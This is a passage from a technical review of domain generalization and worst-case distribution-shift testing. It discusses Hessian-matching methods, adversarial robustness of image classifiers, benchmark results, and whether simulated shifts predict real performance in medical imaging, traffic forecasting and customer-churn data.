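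The Transfer method held up about as well as CORAL and SD in the search, according to the paper's plots, and more steps in the inner loop made it more robust. These results are partly expected, because the test repeats what the method trained against. But the test also includes an unseen target domain, and robustness between the source domains might not have carried over to it.

It is harder to credit Transfer for the OfficeHome result. To save time, Zhang and colleagues started from a network already trained with SD and took a single ascent step per update. SD on its own had the highest target accuracy on OfficeHome and lost only 0.8 points in the search, so much of Transfer's robustness may have come from SD. For a collection of about 470,000 satellite images, they started from an ERM network instead. That comparison is more informative because the plain ERM network is the natural control.

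### Matching Hessians

Hemati and colleagues based their methods on their bound on the transfer measure, which is small when the losses on different domains curve in the same way around the best head. The methods add two penalties to the average source loss, one for differences between the domains' gradients and one for differences between their Hessians.

Computing a full Hessian is slow, so they tried two shortcuts. The first, HGP, matches the product of each domain's Hessian and gradient. This takes only two backward passes through the network, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, and the penalty fades with it. The second, named after Hutchinson's estimator, approximates the diagonal of the Hessian:

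$$\operatorname{diag}(H)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[r\odot(Hr)\big]$$

Here r is a list of random signs, +1 or −1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Entry i of the product is H_ii plus terms containing r_i r_j, which average to zero. The method draws 100 random lists per domain, and on a small digit dataset, training took about four times as long as with ERM.

When the 2021 search was repeated on PACS and OfficeHome, both methods' target accuracy held up well, but without source figures it is unclear how severe the test was.

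On ordinary benchmarks, the results of domain generalization methods depend on how one chooses the training settings. The figures below are average accuracies over PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS (photographs from four older datasets) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles).

| Images used to choose settings | ERM | CORAL | HGP | Hutchinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source domain held out in turn | 66.6% | 67.7% | 66.9% | 68.5% |
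| A sample from all the sources | 67.6% | 68.8% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| A sample from the target | 68.0% | 68.8% | 68.1% | 68.6% |

Hutchinson beats ERM by almost two points under the first rule. Under the second, the two are equal, and on PACS alone Hutchinson is 1.6 points worse. So a method can do well in the search over heads without reliably improving accuracy.

The clearest gains came on ColoredMNIST, with the −90% domain as the target. ERM scored 14.0%, IRM 65.6% and Hutchinson 74.0%, close to the 75% possible without using colour. Most of the gain came from matching gradients. Accuracy was 69.3% without the Hessian penalty and 9.8% without the gradient penalty. This fits the theory, since Hessians do not depend on the labels and the bound assumes that one head suits every domain. The order reversed on PACS with sketches as the target, where accuracy was 79.4% with only the Hessian penalty,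 77.0% with only the gradient penalty and 81.4% with both.

### Moment Alignment

Chen and colleagues' method, CMA, uses the same two penalties but computes the gradients and Hessians exactly. The Hessian of a linear head has a simple formula, so the method doesn't need random signs or extra backward passes. A training step on PACS took 0.73 seconds, compared with 7.33 for Hutchinson and 0.36 for ERM. The fast version needs about 75 GB of memory with OfficeHome's 65 classes, while a slower version needs 13.7 GB.

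On five DomainBed collections, with a small vision transformer, CMA averaged 71.5% and ERM 69.2%. Most of the difference comes from ColoredMNIST, where CMA gained eight points. Its average gain on the other four collections was about one point. Chen and colleagues also chose these models using validation images from the target domain, a selection rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject for benchmarking. They say they aimed to demonstrate the theory, not to beat existing methods.

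In another experiment, they froze a pretrained network, adjusted its features so that one head should suit all the domains, and trained only a linear head. The lowest accuracy on any group rose from 84.6% with ERM to 86.2% with CMA for bird photos with misleading backgrounds, and from 72.2% to 74.2% for celebrity photos. The gains are modest, but this setup matches the theory's assumptions much better than full training does.

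Their main experiments don't include the search over heads. That search would be a natural check, because CMA is designed to reduce exactly the differences that make the transfer measure large.

### Attacks on the images

Models do much worse under the other kind of search, which is over the data. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (2023), Zou and Liu attacked the test images of several domain generalization models. Their attack takes 20 gradient steps to raise the loss on each image, and on the photographic datasets it can change no pixel value by more than 4/255 of its range. This limit applies to each image separately, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average change.

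Under attack, accuracy on unseen domains fell to almost zero. On PACS, it was 0.3% for ERM, 0.0% for VREx, 0.1% for RSC and 1.5% for CDANN, a version of DANN that matches features class by class. Averaged over five datasets, none of these methods exceeded 3%. Training on several domains therefore provides almost no protection against small, deliberately chosen changes. These scores don't give a meaningful ranking of the methods, so they can't be used to judge which copes best with a new style of picture.

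Zou and Liu tested two defences. Adversarial training on all the sources together raised average accuracy under attack to 53.2%, with 93.4% on RotatedMNIST, 48.1% on PACS and 30.2% on OfficeHome. The second, RDANN, also trains an extra head to find pairs of sources whose losses under attack differ, and trains the featurizer to reduce the difference. RDANN closely resembles Transfer, except that its extra head isn't confined to a radius. Its average accuracy under attack was 53.3%, so almost all of the improvement came from ordinary adversarial training.

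In their results, accuracy also depended on the target domain. For RDANN on RotatedMNIST, accuracy under attack was 95.6% when the target was digits rotated by 45°, 90.8% for upright digits and 89.0% for digits rotated by 75°. Domains at the ends of the range were harder with or without adversarial training, so the upright digits that Zhang and colleagues used are one of the two hardest targets in that dataset.

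### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

ERM is still hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites DomainBed's finding that no method it tested beat ERM by more than one point, and later work in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned ERM, outperformed all the recent methods on the same benchmark. It also proves that pooling the sources is suboptimal when the right label for an input depends on the domain, in which case a classifier should take the domain into account. ERM is also hard to beat outside image tasks. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, no alternative training objective significantly beat ERM, and several did worse.

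Papers on new methods report higher scores, but the gains are small. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) improves on the best earlier method by 0.5 points on DomainNet, 0.4 on VLCS and 0.8 on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photos from camera traps at four sites. Its margin over ERM is larger, between 2.7 and 5.9 points.

Results for the same method can also differ widely between runs. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM on TerraIncognita and got 49.0%, compared with the standard published figure of 46.1%. For IB-ERM, a variant that also compresses the features, it got 50.3% instead of the published 56.4%. A new method compared with the published numbers could therefore appear to beat ERM and lose to IB-ERM for reasons unrelated to the methods.

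Averages still hide differences between target domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average of 83.8% on PACS for ERM and 87.3% for GMoE, a transformer with several specialized subnetworks, but on sketches GMoE is slightly worse than ERM (76.7% against 77.1%). Methods have little room to improve on the photo domain, because networks pretrained on ImageNet have already learned from similar photos. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ERM, IRM and the paper's new method all score between 95.0% and 95.2% on that domain.

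Much of the field still uses DomainBed's procedure with a ResNet-50, as *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) does. Some newer benchmarks test a wider range of conditions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares nine methods on combinations of data types, such as video and sound, and also tests corrupted inputs and missing data types.

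### Large pretrained models

The biggest recent gains come from changing the pretrained network. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) adapts CLIP with text prompts that describe possible domains, using no source images. It averages 74.9% with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 82.0% with a larger transformer. The larger network adds about seven points, while the method improves on a similar earlier one by 0.2 and 1.2 points with the two networks.

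Methods that do train on the source domains also rely on CLIP. According to *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), RISE and VL2V train another network to imitate CLIP's image features, while CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP and preserves much of its pretrained knowledge. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides benchmark images by how well CLIP's image and text features matched before fine-tuning. CLIPood came close to the best achievable accuracy on well-matched images and did much worse on the others. The paper concludes that current methods mostly reuse pretrained features and learn few new ones from the source domains.

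This weakens the benchmarks as tests of an unseen domain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the same point about ImageNet-C, a collection of blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded images. Most of those degradations already appear in the web images used to train models. Their replacement uses six new kinds of distortion, and the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* instead fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on a broad range of datasets in which the classes change as well as the style.

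These are still fixed test sets. Worst-case searches on large pretrained models are rare, and most of the work concerns training. *Towards Robust and Fair Vision Learning in Open-World Environments* (2024), for example, searches for the worst distribution around CLIP's training data in order to train on it. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) comes closer to a test by looking for the rotation, hue and saturation that most reduce a CLIP-based model's ability to mark defects in pictures of objects. Performance fell further on the harder of its two datasets. The search is over the data and finds a separate worst case for each image.

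No one seems to have published a search over heads on CLIP or any other large pretrained model, though it would not be difficult to run. Chen and colleagues already trained linear heads on frozen CLIP features, and a tester could start the ascent from those. CLIP also scales image and text features to length 1 before comparing them, so keeping that scaling would avoid one source of unfairness between models. Choosing the starting head would take some thought, because when CLIP classifies images without any training on the sources, its head comes from the text of the class names, and a developer could have ended up with a different head by wording that text differently.

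## Checking worst-case results against real shifts

A worst-case search returns a high loss, a shift that produces it and often a ranking of models. To check whether these results predict poor performance on real data, the tester needs labelled data from real shifted domains that were not used in the search or in choosing the radius. The experiments described earlier did this on a small scale. The sepsis experiment used one other hospital, and the health survey experiment used three models.

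### How to run the check

The tester writes down the predictions, then measures the models on the held-back domains and compares losses, directions of change and rankings.

If the tester has simulated one particular shift, such as a new scanner, the average absolute difference between simulated and real results measures how good the simulation is. A worst-case loss is meant to be the highest loss within the radius, not a prediction for a particular hospital. If the search finds 40% error and the model has 12% error at the held-back hospital, that hospital's shift may just be milder than the worst case. If the model has 45% error at a hospital within the radius, the search missed a worse shift, sampling error aside.

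The direction of change in loss can't be used to check a worst-case search. The ball contains the source distribution, so the worst-case loss is never below the source loss. The search therefore always predicts deterioration, even though real shifts sometimes make a model's task easier.

For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's τ. With n models,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Six models make 15 pairs, so if five pairs swap, τ is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. Ranking is the fairest check on a worst-case search, because overestimating every model's loss by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. The tester should also compute τ for a ranking by ordinary source loss, which costs almost nothing. If the worst-case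 ranking does no better, it hasn't helped to choose a model.

Three studies from 2026 make comparisons of this kind. In all three, the researchers specified the shifts in advance instead of searching within a fixed radius for the worst one. The studies therefore give evidence about parts of a worst-case search, such as the simulator and the distance measure, but only indirect evidence about the search itself.

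### Simulated scanners and patients

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked whether generated images can predict how well a medical classifier will do on a different scanner or patient group. Their generator redraws a real X-ray with one recorded attribute changed, such as the scanner type or the patient's sex, and is designed to keep the patient's anatomy the same.

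They trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one scanner or one sex and tested them on the other, using three network designs with three random seeds each. They compared the real change in performance with the change on generated images and with the change after simple edits such as blurring or more contrast. They also ran an experiment on mammograms from four scanners. The errors below are average absolute differences between predicted and real changes in performance. Performance is scored from 0 to 1, using average precision for X-rays and AUC for mammograms, both of which measure how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Each range covers all the target groups, and the last column uses the simple edit that came closest for each group.

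| Real shift | Direction correct | Kendall's τ | Error, generated images | Error, best simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex, X-rays | 83% | 0.70 | 0.011–0.013 | 0.017–0.018 |
| Scanner, X-rays | 100% | 0.49 | 0.017–0.032 | 0.031–0.041 |
| Both, X-rays | 100% | 0.83 | 0.003–0.032 | 0.011–0.083 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 96% | 0.53 | 0.003–0.031 | 0.004–0.033 |

The 83% is 15 of 18 classifiers and covers only the shifts in recorded sex, where the real changes were small and variable. For the scanner shifts, the generated images also predicted that performance would improve on one of the two scanners, while the simple edits did not. The generated images predicted the size of a change less reliably. On one mammography scanner, they correctly predicted a drop but underestimated it, with an error almost as large as the best simple edit's.

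The scanner result is less useful for choosing a model than its τ of 0.49 suggests. The 18 classifiers make 153 pairs, and in 81 of these the two classifiers were tested on different scanners. Performance rose on one scanner and fell on the other, so ranking classifiers only by which scanner was harder would order those 81 pairs correctly. With the other 72 pairs ordered at random, τ would be about 81/153 = 0.53, slightly above the measured value. So the generated images probably did little to predict which of two classifiers would do better on the same scanner. The value of 0.70 for recorded sex is too high to explain this way.

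The conditions were also favourable. The generator had trained on images from the target scanners and from both sexes, though without diagnoses. Stammel and colleagues also matched the real groups on pneumonia rate and age, whereas a new hospital could differ in both. The method suits a developer who has unlabelled images from the new scanner, but it can't simulate a scanner without images from it.

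### Severe shifts that do no harm

A tester who calibrates a radius on known domains may assume that more distant domains do more damage. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this in *Severe but Harmless* with two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on data from 1,248 traffic sensors. They defined three shifts in each of three datasets: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one set of sensors to another. They measured severity mainly by the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of raw readings. These are the results for San Diego, where distance is in vehicles per 15 minutes:

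| Shift | Distance | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| To weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| To other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| To off-peak hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The mildest shift by distance was the only harmful one. Across all nine shifts, the rank correlation between severity and change in error was −0.47, though that is too few shifts to establish a negative relation. Part of the negative correlation arises because quiet roads are easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured how much skill the models lost relative to a simple historical average, instead of the change in error, the correlation was 0.02.

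The models' design explains why distance can be so uninformative. Both models rescale recent readings by their own mean and standard deviation before forecasting, and reverse the rescaling afterwards. A forecaster f of this kind satisfies

$$f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b\qquad(a>0)$$

If every reading rises by b, the forecast also rises by b and the error stays the same, but the Wasserstein distance is |b|, which can be arbitrarily large.

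Model rankings changed little under the shifts on two of the three datasets, where Kendall's τ was at least 0.905. On San Diego weekends, τ was only 0.333, and Chronos-2 dropped from second of six models to fifth, behind the historical average.

The researchers then tried to fix the weekend failure. Adapting Chronos-2 to each new stretch of readings, with a procedure tuned on weekdays, reduced its training loss on weekdays by 13.1% but raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles. Retraining a specialized traffic network on weekdays alone didn't help much either. That network's weekend error was 29.3 when it was trained only on weekdays and 15.4 when it was trained on the same amount of data with weekends included. For the pretrained models, the best remedy was to use the historical average on weekends, which gave an error of 21.6.

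These results are consistent with a worst-case bound, which covers every distribution within the radius and allows a nearby one to do more harm than a distant one. But they make the radius hard to choose. A radius of 50 would exclude weekends, the one San Diego shift that mattered. A radius of 142 would include off-peak hours, but their distance comes largely from a harmless change of level. The search could use that same distance for damaging changes and find a worst case far worse than any shift in real traffic.

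Measuring distance after the models' own rescaling did not predict the change in error any better. These distances don't depend on the order of readings in time, so they can't detect a change in the timing of rush hour. The study covers only traffic and two models, and holding out different sensors changed the San Diego sensor shift from harmless to harmful.

### Population changes and recording faults

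Two shifts can look identical in the inputs and still need different balls. Suppose a music service predicts which customers will cancel, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening may fall because customers are losing interest, in which case more of them will cancel, or because a database fault replaces some people's listening time with zero, which doesn't affect the cancellation rate. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* and compare ways to estimate a model's performance before new labels arrive.

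One method reweights old labelled customers to match the new inputs. Another, optimal transport, matches old customers to new ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then transfers the old labels to the new customers. These methods closely resemble the two main ways to search over distributions, which are reweighting examples and altering them while keeping their labels fixed. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cancellations that are correct with the share of actual cancellations that the model detects.

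| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works for one cause of shift and does worse than assuming no change for the other. A tester who expects a different population should therefore reweight examples, and one who expects faulty recording should move examples and keep their labels. When both happen, neither method is adequate alone, which is a reason to use searches that allow both kinds of change and penalize each.

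Leest and colleagues reproduced a known fault in the old labelled data, then reweighted those data using features the fault didn't affect. They tested this combination on three datasets that change over time and twelve from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). On the cancellation data with missing values, its average error in estimating F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change. The combination was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change did slightly better for F1 on loan defaults with missing values.

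The population changes were real, but the researchers simulated the faults and assumed the tester had identified them. In a twelve-week demonstration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults. Size again predicted harm poorly. In week 6, a fault that affected many customers' profiles was hardly worth repairing.

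### From specified shifts to a search

A simulator that predicts the effect of a specified shift accurately may be less accurate for a shift selected by a search, because the search tends to select shifts whose harm the simulator exaggerates. Direct reweighting had the same problem with the generated celebrity faces. If an image generator's predictions are off by 0.03 for an ordinary change of scanner, they could be off by much more for the worst combination of attributes within some radius.

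Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) come closer to a worst-case test in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. They subject forecasting models to eight simulated faults, including drift, noise, stuck sensors and missing data, and report the result for the most damaging one. They draw the severity of each fault at random, so the reported result is the worst of eight averages, and a single severe fault could do more harm. Models can rank differently by error under the worst fault than by ordinary error, so the test adds information. But the faults are synthetic, and Windmann and colleagues say that anyone deploying a model must still validate it against faults recorded in their own system.

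A proper check of a fixed-radius search would combine these designs. For example, a researcher could search over mixtures of scanner, sex and age, rank a dozen classifiers by worst-case loss, and compare that ranking with the classifiers' results at several real hospitals.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

In many balls, the inputs can change but the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined how often real shifts behave this way, using five tabular datasets on subjects such as income, health insurance and road accidents, with natural shifts between places and years. Hongseok Namkoong, one of the co-authors, also helped develop several of the worst-case methods described earlier.

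To separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and labels, the researchers reweighted the source and target data so that the inputs had the same distribution in both. Any remaining difference in accuracy must come from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Among 169 pairs of domains where accuracy fell by more than eight points, such changes accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of cases. (Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give this share as 80%.) Changes in the inputs were so rarely the main cause that the researchers had to construct a strong example by resampling people of different ages.

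An income model trained in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from the changed relation between the features and income. Liu and colleagues suspected that language affects income differently there. When they added English proficiency as a feature, the loss shrank to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota.

A ball that varies only the inputs would miss most of that loss. Suppose 100 Californians have identical recorded features and 90 of them earn more than $50,000. A model that predicts a high income for all of them has 10% error. If only 60 of 100 people in Puerto Rico with the same features earn that much, the error there is 40%. Reweighting the Californians by their recorded features cannot reproduce this error, because those features are the same for all of them.

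Reweighting inputs and labels together can reproduce it, at a KL divergence of 0.31 nats. As shown earlier, though, a test that reweights both freely ranks classifiers only by their average error. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* describes a compromise for building prediction intervals, which corrects for the change in inputs by reweighting and puts an f-divergence ball only around the probability of the label given the input. A tester with unlabelled target data could do the same, and the radius would then have to cover only the part of the shift that can't be estimated from unlabelled data.

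Keeping the labels fixed is easier to defend for images. People usually label a picture from what it shows, so Liu and colleagues expect strong changes in the relation between picture and label to be less common. Their data come only from economics and transport.

They also found that rankings depend on the kind of shift. Source accuracy explained 75% of the variation in target accuracy for a shift between years in New York, where mainly the inputs changed, but only 19% for a shift from California to Puerto Rico. Methods that train against a worst case did well on some shifts and badly on others, and they improved notably when the researchers tuned them on target data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also notes that such methods have proved ineffective on real shifts in tabular data. These results concern training, but choosing the ball without knowing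 anything about the target is one likely reason for them, and it applies to tests too.

### The dispute over pessimism

Critics say that worst cases are too pessimistic to guide decisions, partly because the ball contains domains that couldn't exist. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that Wasserstein balls can include many distributions inconsistent with the source. The usual alternative, an f-divergence ball, may leave out the real target. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, by Thams and colleagues, similarly criticizes balls that let everything vary at once, and gives the example of an absurd worst case in which a clinic tests only healthy patients.

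Another complaint is that rare events dominate the result. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a compromise, probabilistically robust learning, in which a model must be robust to most changes instead of all. A test based on this idea would draw changes from a chosen distribution, discard the most damaging 5%, for example, and report the highest remaining loss.

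Defenders reply that averages hide failures. Over the whole San Diego test period, Chronos-2 had an error of 21.7 vehicles and the historical average had an error of 27.9, so anyone who chose Chronos-2 for its lower overall error would have had the worse forecast every weekend. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes attention to the worst case as a valuable change of mindset, but concedes that designing meaningful sets of shifts is an open problem. Defenders also say that constraints can make the shifts more realistic. Thams and colleagues set bounds on changes that an expert can interpret, and *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) penalizes distance so that the search produces outcomes that are "adverse but plausible".

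Much of the criticism is about training, where pessimism produces a cautious model that makes worse predictions in ordinary conditions. A pessimistic test leaves the model unchanged, but it may lead a hospital to reject a good model or collect data it didn't need. This matters less if the tester uses the result only to compare models or to decide what to investigate.

The middle option also has a problem, because what counts as "most changes" depends on how often the tester samples each one. If weekends made up 4% of the simulated conditions, the test could discard them as extreme, even though they are two days of every seven.

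The defenders' argument depends on someone knowing which constraints are realistic. In San Diego, shrinking the ball to exclude extreme shifts would have excluded weekends last, but a small enough radius would still have excluded them. In the tables that Liu and colleagues studied, fixing the relation between inputs and labels would have hidden most of the damage, even though it sounds like a modest assumption. Testing on held-back real domains is the best way to catch such a mistake, because it can show that a constraint excludes a shift that has already happened.
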